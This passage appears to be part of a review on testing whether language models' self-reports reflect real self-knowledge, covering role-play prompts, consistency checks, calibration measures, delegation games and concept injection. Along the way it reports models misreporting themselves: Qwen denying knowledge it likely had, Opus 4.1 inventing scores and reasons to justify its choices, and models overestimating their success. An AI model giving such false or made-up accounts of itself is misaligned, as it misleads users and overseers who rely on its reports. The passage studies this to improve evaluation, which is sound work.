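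To find out whether the models' ordinary denials of experience were lies, Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers on hidden states, using questions with known answers. In some training examples, they told the model to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so that a classifier could learn to separate what the model took to be true from what it was about to write. The output of their most reliable classifier matched the denials of experience, but not Qwen's denials of knowledge about fraud or hacking that it very likely had. This is evidence against models role-playing their denials of experience, though a model can be sincere and still be wrong.

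Šekrst's objection applies to a model's denials as well as its claims. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens in the dialogues that OLMo 2's developers used to turn it into an assistant, compared with 0.28 times per billion in a large collection of web text similar to its earlier training data. The developers chose those dialogues, so the model's standard denial is mainly evidence of their choice. The largest model Šekrst tested has only 1.4 billion parameters, and bigger models may differ. But an evaluator should be as wary of "I am a language model and cannot inspect my reasoning" as of "I have inspected my reasoning".

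Even the formatting of a question can affect how a model describes itself. A chat program surrounds each message with hidden markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst left these markers out, most of the trained self-description disappeared, and the model largely wrote as it had before its assistant training. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports the same kind of switch and reproduces the disclaiming style by steering hidden states.

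### Asking the same question again

A simple way to test a self-report is to ask the same question again in a fresh conversation. The model starts its answer from the same hidden states each time, so the answers differ only because of random sampling. If the model claims memories of earlier conversations in one answer and denies having any in another, at least one of the answers is wrong.

*Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (de Lima Prestes, 2026) reports the most extensive test of this kind. Five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were asked 21 questions about topics such as identity, memory and agency. Each model answered every question ten times at each of three sampling temperatures, which gave 3,150 answers. A classifier then checked pairs of answers to the same question for contradictions. At the middle temperature, it found them in 9% of pairs from StableLM Zephyr, the most consistent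 model, and in 32% of pairs from TinyLlama.

Lower temperatures usually made the models more consistent. StableLM Zephyr was an exception, with contradictions falling from 16% of pairs at the lowest temperature to 8% at the highest, even though its answers became less similar in meaning. De Lima Prestes concludes that apparent stability in these models is fragile and depends on the settings. The models are small by current standards, and each answer was limited to 100 tokens.

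Similarity scores can easily miss contradictions between answers, a problem that extends beyond this study. "I have memories" and "I have no memories" contradict each other but share most of their words and their whole topic. In the study, ten people rated how consistent 80 pairs of answers were. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the overlap in wording (0.07) or with a standard measure of similarity in meaning (0.08). They correlated much more strongly with the contradiction classifier's scores (−0.71, negative because more contradiction means less consistency).

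This weakens a result that would otherwise bear directly on Berg and colleagues' prompt. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, gave that prompt to a Gemini model and then asked about its experience, 30 times per question. The answers scored 0.343 for instability, where 0 means that all answers are alike, compared with 0.192 for questions about free will and other philosophical puzzles and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer. Balani and Panda reduced each answer to a stance and a reason before comparing them, which helps, but the comparison still relied on similarity in meaning. They also used the self-referential prompt only before the questions about experience, so the instability could come from the prompt or from the topic.

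Consistency is also easy to achieve without any self-knowledge. A model that has learned one disclaimer by heart will repeat it every time.

### Passing one role-play test and failing four others

Telling a model to play a part, and checking whether its score changes, looks like a direct test for role-play. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, included such a check in a set of tests called TCAS. In February 2026, they ran the parts that need only text on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The model answered three questions, about the consistency of its self-description, a contradiction to repair and its continuity, each in five paraphrases. A judge marked every answer for specific claims, acknowledgement of uncertainty and internal coherence. The score for each question rewards high marks that stay steady across paraphrases:

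score = mean mark − 0.7 × standard deviation of the marks

GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 0.803 out of 1. When Hughes and Nguyen told it to play a fully conscious entity, its score fell by 0.011, well within the limit of 0.05 they set in advance. The model failed all four remaining tests. Three of those results were inversions, which they had defined beforehand as results that went against the prediction, usually by more than 0.15.

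| What changed | What Hughes and Nguyen predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Marks vary more, but the score stays stable | Failed, with an inversion |
| Context cut short | Answers become less specific but stay coherent | Failed |
| Framing that plays the model's inner life up or down | The self-description resists both | Failed, with an inversion |
| An instruction that conflicts with its earlier self-description | The model resists | Failed, with an inversion |

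These results are compatible because the score measures how well the model writes about itself, whatever it claims. In its normal voice, the model might write, "I produce text from patterns, though I can't observe the process directly." Playing a conscious entity, it might write, "I notice a pull towards one answer, though I can't be certain what it is." Both sentences are fairly specific, admit uncertainty and make sense, so they could get the same score despite making opposite claims. Averaging can also hide changes. If the role raised the model's score for specificity by 0.3 and lowered its score for admitting uncertainty by 0.3, the mean would stay the same.

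Two of the other tests check whether a model keeps to its self-description when prompted to depart from it, and GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The simplest explanation is that it follows instructions, as its developers intended. Its failure under changed temperature is weaker evidence, because the prediction partly conflicts with the formula. Hughes and Nguyen expected the marks to vary more, but the formula subtracts variation. Even with the same mean, a rise in the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.32 would lower the score by 0.154, enough for an inversion.

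The judge was also GPT-5.2 Pro. A model may favour the style it writes in, and it is likely to miss the same problems when it grades an answer as when it writes one. If it rates its own careful hedging highly in either role, the role-play test will show no change. The same bias could exaggerate differences in the other tests, so it casts some doubt on all the scores. Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge the problem and recommend human raters and judges from other model families. They withheld a probability of consciousness because they had planned to report one only after measuring how style affects human raters, which they had not done.

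### Words that models invent for their own states

In all of these experiments, people judge the text. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, compared a model's text with hidden states recorded while the model was writing it. Dadfar asked the model for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?". Dadfar also invited it to invent words for what it found, asked for one final word and allowed it to report nothing.

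The prompt's framing had a large effect on the models' word choice. In tests on Claude, ChatGPT and Grok models, all 34 final words under a neutral prompt described experience, such as "wondering". When the prompt described the model as mere processing, 91% of 37 final words were mechanical, such as "process". Dadfar later compared framing in Llama 3.1 70B with steering along a direction associated with self-examination. Changing the framing shifted the density of introspective words by 1.17 standard deviations, about twice as much as steering did (0.59).

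Dadfar then tested whether the use of particular words correlated with measurements of the hidden states. Across 50 runs of the same Llama model, runs with more words like "loop" and "recursive" also had hidden states that were more similar in size from one token to the next, with a correlation of 0.44. As a control, Dadfar had the model write about roller coasters, knitting and other things with loops. The model used these words about nine times as often, but the correlation was only 0.05. In Qwen 2.5-32B, the use of "mirror" and similar words had a correlation of 0.62 with slow fluctuations in the size of the hidden states when the model examined itself, and −0.09 in ordinary descriptions.

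Because of this control, Dadfar did not count one of the candidate links as introspective. Words like "surge" tracked the peak size of Llama's hidden states during self-examination (0.44), but tracked it more closely in descriptions of waves and financial markets (0.60).

The "loop" result is weaker than it looks. "Pull", which is the prompt's name for an observation and not an introspective word, correlated at 0.40 with the same measurement. The descriptive control also had only 25 runs, so a gap as large as the one between 0.44 and 0.05 could occur by chance about one time in ten. The contrast for "mirror" is much better supported.

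Neither result shows that the model was reading its own state. A list of 1,000 observations easily becomes repetitive, and repetitive text could both make successive hidden states more alike and lead the model to write "loop", since it can see the repetition in its context. An essay about roller coasters doesn't have that list format, so a better control would be a 1,000-item list about roller coasters, written by the same model and measured the same way. Dadfar had a commercial model write a list about a forest and found no introspective words, but had no access to the model's hidden states.

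Dadfar also found that when steering made the size of Llama's hidden states vary more, words like "shimmer" tended to appear more often (a correlation of 0.36). Steering changes the text as well as the hidden states, so the same doubt applies. Dadfar accepts that such a correspondence is not self-knowledge. Concept injection, which leaves the prompt unchanged, is a more direct test.

### Readers see more mind in reflective text

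A model's statements about itself can sway the people who read these transcripts. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how likely a chatbot was to be conscious, based on samples of its conversation. Text in which the chatbot reflected on its own thinking raised the ratings significantly. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), which reviews the study, notes that expressed emotion also went with higher ratings, while displays of knowledge went with lower ones. The sample was small and entirely Korean, and participants differed a lot in how they judged. Those who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often gave higher ratings, so familiarity doesn't seem to protect against the effect.

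A protocol such as Spezia's prompts a model for both self-reflection and emotion, the two features that raised the ratings. After months of reading such transcripts, the protocol's author is badly placed to judge whether the model has gained anything.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes varying the outward signs of a mind separately from the system that produces them. For the invoices, the company could delete the reflective sentences from half of the answers, leave the sums unchanged, and ask people which answers came from a model that had checked its work. Any difference in how people judged the two halves would measure their bias, because the work is identical.

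The style may also affect the model. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) reports on conversations between chatbots and users simulated by language models. The chatbot's style changed how much mind it attributed to itself, but not how much the simulated users attributed to it. Simulated users are a poor guide to how people react. The change in the chatbot is easier to believe, since everything it writes about itself becomes part of its own input.

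### Five checks on a self-report

When a model using a protocol says it has checked an invoice, evaluators can run the following tests before counting that report as evidence. Each test uses many invoices, with a new conversation every time. A report that fails the tests depends heavily on the prompt or the judge. One that passes is at least stable, although a memorised sentence would be stable too.

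1. Paraphrase the question at least five ways. Leave out the protocol's special vocabulary in some versions, and reverse the question in others ("Did you skip the check?"). Compare what the answers claim, since similar wording can hide a contradiction.
2. Inflate the model's opinion of itself. Tell it that it has exceptional self-awareness, or ask it to play a character who does, and count both the claims of checking and the invoices on which it visibly adds the lines again. If only the claims increase, the prompt has changed how the model talks about its work.
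3. Deflate it. Tell the model that it is only matching patterns and can't examine its own work. If it stops reporting checks but still adds the lines again, its denials are unreliable as well.
4. Permit "nothing to report", and say that this is an acceptable answer. Include some tasks with almost nothing to monitor, such as copying out the invoice number. A model that describes doubts and an "inner echo" there too is probably filling in a form.
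5. Use an independent judge, either people or a model from another family, as *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) did for reports that were hard to classify. The judge should not know which prompt produced an answer, should have a category for uncertainty, and should mark what the answer claims separately from how thoughtful it sounds. Someone should also read a sample of the answers alongside the judge's marks, which is how the puzzle about Claude 4 Opus comes to light.

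## Measuring self-knowledge through answers and choices

If a model's claim to have checked an invoice comes from a working check, the claim should appear more often with correct totals than with incorrect ones. An evaluator can test this without relying on what the model says about its mind, either by comparing the model's confidence with its results or by giving it choices that it can make well only if it knows where it is likely to fail.

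### Calibration and the area under the curve

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the share of answers that are right. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − mean confidence|

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the example of a model that states 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is no help in finding mistakes. A second model states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and gets 80% right. Its calibration error is 0.16, but a user could find every mistake by picking out the answers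 with 60% confidence.

The area under the curve measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, the same test that Ghasemabadi and Niu used for their added component:

area = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(confidence is equal)

Cacioli's first model gets 0.5, no better than guessing, and the second gets 1. The area doesn't depend on how high the confidence is, so a model that gives 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong also gets 1. The area also tends to rise when the questions get easier, even if the model's self-knowledge stays the same.

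### A protocol that makes a model hedge

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". The evaluator runs the questions with and without a role-play protocol, and the model gets 60 right both times.

| Answers marked "sure" | Of the 60 right | Of the 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the protocol | 54 | 30 |
| With the protocol | 42 | 19 |

The model now hedges on 39 questions instead of 16, and its transcripts look more thoughtful. Its calibration error also falls from 0.24 to 0.14 if the evaluator reads "sure" as 90% and "unsure" as 50%.

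A simple sensitivity index roughly separates caution from self-knowledge. The hit rate is the share of right answers marked "sure", and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers marked "sure". The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28.

index = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)  
without the protocol: z(0.90) − z(0.75) = 0.61  
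with the protocol: z(0.70) − z(0.475) = 0.59

By this index, the protocol made the model more cautious but did not change its self-knowledge. The model hedges on 23 more answers, of which 12 are right and 11 are wrong.

Those hedges may still be useful. A clerk who rechecked the 23 answers would find 11 mistakes, compared with about eight in 23 answers picked at random from those the model was originally sure about. But the model could already separate its answers that well, and simply asking it to say "sure" only when very sure might have had the same effect. The evaluator could get the better calibration even more easily, by reading "sure" as 64%, the share of "sure" answers that were right without the protocol.

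### Why meta-d′ is the better index

The simple index assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that this assumption fails because the normal curves in a two-choice task describe the evidence for the two options. Right and wrong answers come from different parts of those curves, and these parts have different shapes. The simple index can therefore change just because someone becomes more or less cautious.

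Fleming and Lau prefer meta-d′, which compares confidence with that of an ideal observer. Its unit comes from d′, the usual measure of how well someone tells two options apart:

d′ = z(share of A items answered A) − z(share of B items answered A)

The ideal observer receives noisy evidence, picks the option it favours and says "sure" when the evidence is stronger than some threshold k. For an observer with sensitivity m and no preference for A or B:

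hit rate = Φ(m/2 − k) ÷ Φ(m/2)  
false-alarm rate = Φ(−m/2 − k) ÷ Φ(−m/2)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts standard deviations back into a proportion. The evaluator enters the two observed rates and solves for m, which is meta-d′, and k, which accounts for the observer's caution. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ adjusts for how well the model does the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that it reflects only 70% of it.

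If the 100 questions had two options each, meta-d′ would be about 1.3 without the protocol and 1.0 with it. A model that kept its meta-d′ of 1.3 and only became more cautious would have been sure of about 16 wrong answers instead of 19, and its simple index would have risen to 0.75. The simple index is instead nearly the same with and without the protocol, which reflects a slight fall in meta-d′. But a difference of three answers out of 40 is well within chance, so it is still sensible to conclude that the protocol shows no gain in self-knowledge.

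A model that gets 60% right on two-option questions has a d′ of 0.51, so the ratios are 2.6 and 2.0, which are oddly high. Taken literally, they mean that the model's confidence draws on more evidence than its answers do. A more likely cause is that the test mixes easy and hard questions, while the method assumes roughly constant difficulty. A model that can tell which questions are hard will score well by being confident on the easy ones and hedging on the hard ones, as Cao and colleagues' models mostly seemed to do.

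Meta-d′ has other limits. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from human experiments and found none ideal. Both meta-d′ and the area rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest version of a task, while the ratio hardly changed. Meta-d′ also depended moderately on people's overall confidence, and the ratio somewhat less. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person. A comparison of two prompts usually needs more, because the simple index in the example has a standard error of about 0.3 in each arm.

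The confidence scale also matters. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to models' stated confidence on different scales. On the usual 0–100 scale, more than 78% of the ratings fell on three round numbers, which leaves little detail to analyse. A protocol and its control should therefore use the same scale.

### Open-ended answers

An invoice total isn't a choice between two options, so it has no d′, and meta-d′ has nothing to refer to. Cacioli used meta-d′ in an earlier version of the study and then dropped it for this reason. The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

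information share = I(correct; confidence) ÷ H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the confidence score, and I is how much seeing the score reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I/H is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it reveals every mistake. Small samples inflate the ratio, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence scores many times and subtracts the average result.

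In the hedging example, without that correction, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Area under the curve | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Simple index | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Meta-d′, if the questions had two options | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Information share | 2.9% | 3.8% |

Calibration error is the measure that makes the protocol look best. The other measures change slightly and in different directions, and with only 100 questions, all of those changes could be due to chance. The area and the information share rise partly because the model now uses its two labels more evenly. Finer ratings would make both measures less sensitive to how cautious the model is.

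Cacioli measured confidence in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. On trivia questions, the information share ranged from 15% to 30%. Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four, but its confidence was the least informative.

The earlier versions also reported that the models' ranking by self-knowledge was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. That result disappeared when Cacioli found a fault in the automatic scoring, which often marked a right answer wrong if it was inside a longer sentence. The scoring missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. A role-play protocol tends to produce longer answers, so the same fault could make it look better or worse than it is. Someone should check a sample from each arm by hand.

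### The Delegate Game

Because animals can't say how confident they are, researchers let them skip trials and see whether they skip the ones they would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for language models.

Ackerman first had each model answer 447 science questions from the GPQA test and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. In the Delegate Game, the model sees a record of 50 earlier questions, with its own answers unmarked and a teammate's results marked right or wrong. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes no request for a confidence rating. To play well, the model has to pass the teammate the questions that it in particular would get wrong.

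A model could still do fairly well by passing on any question that looks hard, which an outsider could also do. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, the share of characters that were not letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A partial correlation measures how closely two things vary together after accounting for such controls.

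The 17 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. Many showed a significant partial correlation between getting a question right in the earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game. The highest correlation was only 0.3, and few models showed a significant one on all four question sets. Newer models tended to do better.

Correctness is a demanding yardstick, because a model can be sincerely sure and wrong. Ackerman also used the entropy of each model's answer probabilities, which is near zero when one option dominates and highest when all four are equally likely:

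entropy = −sum over options of p × log p

The partial correlation with entropy tests whether a model acts on whatever uncertainty it has, even if that uncertainty is a poor guide to the truth. For the best model, it was nearly 0.5. Squaring the correlations shows that, after the controls, correctness accounted for at most 9% of the variation in models' choices, and entropy for at most about 25%.

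The reply format could produce the effect without any assessment of confidence. The models choose in a single step between four answer letters and a letter for passing. If a model's probability is spread across the four answers, each gets a small share, and the letter for passing can end up the most likely choice. So Ackerman ran a version in which the model first decides only whether to answer or pass. The effect shrank in the models tested but generally remained.

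The surface cues often predicted choices as well as the models' own uncertainty did, and the models sometimes used these cues badly. Several passed more often on factual questions with a numerical answer, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models tended not to pass. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with the teammate than the stronger of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

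The game also shows why choices are better evidence than explanations. When Ackerman let Opus 4.1 explain its decisions, it sometimes made up a score for itself on the 50 earlier questions, though the record didn't include one. It claimed to have got 22% right in one explanation and 64% in another. The invented scores tended to fit the choice it was about to make.

### The Second Chance Game

Recognizing that an answer is unreliable is different from predicting what the answer would be. Ackerman's Second Chance Game repeats a question from the earlier test without showing the model its previous answer. The prompt includes a statement, which may be false, that this answer was wrong, and an instruction to choose a different one. To succeed reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that answer.

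Models also change their answers for no good reason when the wording around a question changes. In a control version, the prompt therefore says that the response was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. The score is:

normalised lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the control) ÷ (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.5, about the highest of any model.

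A model could also get a positive lift by guessing, by picking an option it finds implausible or by making its choices noisier. Ackerman tested for each of these:

- A guessing model would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong. All the models with a positive lift did better than that.
- A model that picks implausible options would not favour its original second choice. Some models showed no clear preference for it.
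- A noisier model would have higher entropy in the game than in the earlier test. Grok 3 and Qwen 3, among others, did.

Of the twelve model versions analyzed, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every test on both sets of multiple-choice questions. A non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed only on the science questions. Even the successful models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first, which is strange because a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and avoid.

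### Tests of models from 2026

Most of the models in Ackerman's games are now old. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models, many of them newer, on 524 questions. After each answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it. The main measure was:

withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average gap of 39 percentage points and GPT-5.4 had 28. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong, and had a gap of −1. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, which would have made its transcripts look extremely self-critical, although nearly all of those answers were right.

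A model's caution also affects this measure. In the hedging example, treating "unsure" as a withdrawal would raise the gap from 15 to 22.5 points. Each model answered each question only once. The large difference between Sonnet and Gemini is probably real, but it could come partly from how readily each withdraws an answer when asked. Cacioli reports that the more accurate models tended to have less self-knowledge, citing the reversed ranking from the other study. That ranking has since disappeared, and accuracy and the gap are almost uncorrelated in the battery's own data (0.16).

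In another task, the model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that they monitor their answers but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand. However, answering directly is the best policy for any model that is more likely to be right than wrong, and Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so harder questions would be a better test.

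Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, used a method closer to a role-play protocol. They let reasoning models work on a question, then inserted one sentence at the end of the reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then either answered or called a tool for help. This is the earlier swap test, with confidence stated in words instead of as a number.

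Across nine open-weight models, the sentence of doubt raised the rate of asking for help by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the sentence of confidence. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, two much larger models, the difference was 53 to 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability, two points more than if decisions had been changed at random. Without an inserted sentence, the models asked for help slightly more often on questions they would have failed, but the changes caused by the inserted doubt followed this pattern only weakly.

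A protocol that makes a model write "I sense uncertainty here" may therefore have an effect, even a large one, on what the model does next. It will pass the swap test, but the model may still ask for help with the wrong invoices. The experimenters wrote these sentences, though, and a doubt that the model writes itself could better identify the invoices it needs help with.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found a different weakness, which was that all the models' estimates of their own success were too high. Their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. Most models could predict their success better than chance, but newer models were generally no better at it, except for Claude models.

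### Prediction by the model and by an outsider

A model can judge its confidence well and delegate well using knowledge that an outsider could share, such as which kinds of invoice are hard to read. To test for privileged access, an experimenter checks whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same evidence does.

The classic test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models questions such as "What is the second character of your output?" about prompts they had not answered, and allowed no written reasoning. It then ran the prompts to get the true answers. Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%.

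After both models were trained on the same records, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself moved towards the new behaviour. They had no success with longer outputs, such as stories.

An outside model can fail simply because it is a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open-weight models, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. They measured how strongly a model preferred one sentence to another, both from the probabilities it gave the sentences and from its answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. If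 a model has privileged access, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely the more alike the two models were, and that being the same model gave no further advantage. This weakens the 17-point result, because Llama and GPT-4o are quite different models. It doesn't refute that result, since the tasks differ and Song and colleagues didn't train models to predict themselves. Lindsey reads the studies together as evidence that language models can model themselves better than they model others, because they share their own learned abstractions, but not as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

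The same test casts doubt on a case that Comșa and Shanahan had accepted as minimal introspection, in which a model reports its own sampling temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares these reports with guesses by other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. The model's reports were no more accurate than the other models' guesses. The model was judging the style of the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

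Later results are divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations by stronger models did. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning. But the outside explanations came from other model families, so the advantage may again come from similarity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The other model did as well as the model itself, which is strong evidence against privileged access on that task because the two models aren't especially alike. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

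### Running the tests with and without a protocol

None of these experiments tested a role-play protocol like Spezia's, but all of them could. The evaluator runs each test with a plain prompt, with the protocol, and with a matched control that omits the talk of self-awareness. A fourth condition that only asks for more caution takes little extra work and is worth adding.

For the confidence measures, every arm should use the same questions and scale. Accuracy may differ between arms, so the evaluator should compare accuracy along with the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ on two-option questions and the information share on open-ended ones. Grouping the questions by difficulty and repeating the analysis within each group shows whether the model's confidence predicts correctness beyond what question difficulty explains.

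In the Delegate Game, the evaluator has to measure which questions the model gets right separately in each arm, because the protocol may change that too. A model that reasons at length often ends up nearly certain of its answer, which leaves little entropy to measure. The evaluator can instead run each question several times and count how often the answer changes. A trial needs about 1,400 questions in each arm to distinguish a partial correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.3.

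The timing of the model's decision to answer or pass also matters. If the protocol leads the model to add up an invoice twice and pass when the totals disagree, its choices will improve without any access to its hidden states. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can predict its own errors should require the decision before any written work.

The Second Chance Game needs its neutral control in every arm, because a long and unusual prompt can make answers less stable. Suppose a model with a plain prompt changes 20% of its answers in the control and 40% in the game, and with the protocol it changes 45% in the control and 55% in the game. The protocol raises the change rate in the game by 15 points, but the lift falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

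| Change under the protocol, compared with the matched control | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More hedging or passing, with the same sensitivity or partial correlation | The model is more cautious |
| Lower calibration error, with the same sensitivity | Its stated confidence fits its accuracy better, but it separates right from wrong no better |
| Higher sensitivity overall, but not among questions of similar difficulty | It is better at spotting hard questions |
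| Higher partial correlation with its own uncertainty, after controls for difficulty | It acts more on its own uncertainty |
| Higher lift, together with higher entropy | It may only be answering more randomly |
| Higher lift that survives all three checks | It is better at anticipating its own answers |
| More talk of self-monitoring, with no change in any test | The protocol has changed how it describes itself |

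The outside-observer test measures how well the model and an outsider each predict the model's behaviour, both with the plain prompt and with the protocol. The outsider should be a model as closely related as possible to the one being tested, and should get the same prompt and records. Suppose they must predict which invoices the model will get wrong. With the plain prompt, the model's predictions are right 60% of the time and the outsider's 58%. If the protocol raises these figures to 68% and 66%, it has probably made the model's mistakes easier for anyone to predict. If it raises them to 68% and 59%, the model's advantage has grown from two points to nine, and the protocol has probably helped it use information that the outsider lacks. Even then, the model may just be working out its answer in advance and basing its prediction on the result, which Singh and colleagues would not count as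 introspection.

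## Testing whether self-reports depend on internal states

If a model predicts its own mistakes better than a closely related model can predict them, it must have information that the other model lacks. This comparison doesn't show where in the network that information is, or whether the model's self-reports depend on it. To find out, experimenters change a hidden state directly, without changing the input text, and see whether the self-reports change.

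### Injecting a concept

Lindsey used this method, concept injection, on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. The main experiment has five steps:

1. Build the vector. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the hidden state at one layer just before the reply starts. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder is a list of numbers that roughly stands for bread.
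2. Explain the experiment to the model. The prompt tells it that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. Add the vector at the chosen layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer: new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × concept vector.
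4. Run the same prompt without adding anything.
5. Count the results. A trial is a success if the model says that it detects a thought, names the right concept, reports the detection before it mentions the concept, and writes coherently. A claimed detection when nothing was added is a false alarm.

Lindsey tried many layers and strengths, and Opus 4.1's best result was success on about 20% of trials, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. The publicly released versions gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

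The order in step 5 matters because a model that has started writing about bread can infer the injected concept from its own words. In one failed trial, with the vector for "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had changed the text without producing a correct report. In another trial, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and then changed its answer. The changed answer doesn't count as a correct report either, since any reader could have spotted the stray word.

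The injected vectors might make a model say yes more often, whatever the question. To check, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers no to, and the rate of yes answers did not rise. Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model reported any, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% of the time with a concept injected. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection showed any sign of the right concept. A yes to this question is therefore weak evidence, and the question is much closer than the explained version to "What is my state?" in Spezia's protocol.

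### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state, which a mere inclination to say "love" would not require.

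Concept injection tests the first three criteria well. The experimenter knows what was added, can compare runs with and without it, and can discard trials in which the model might have read the answer in its own text. The evidence for the fourth is indirect. A vector for bread has no obvious link to the word "yes", so a model that answers yes must have computed something further about its state, perhaps only that the state didn't fit the context. Lindsey acknowledges that this does not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

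A successful report can also contain invented details. When Opus 4.1 calls an injected thought "overly intense", the experiment confirms the injection and its topic, but not how the thought felt or whether it felt like anything.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a model checking its own work. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the trial but added the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no such effect. The model seems to have based its judgment of whether it meant the word partly on its earlier hidden states.

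### When only the prompt pushes the concept

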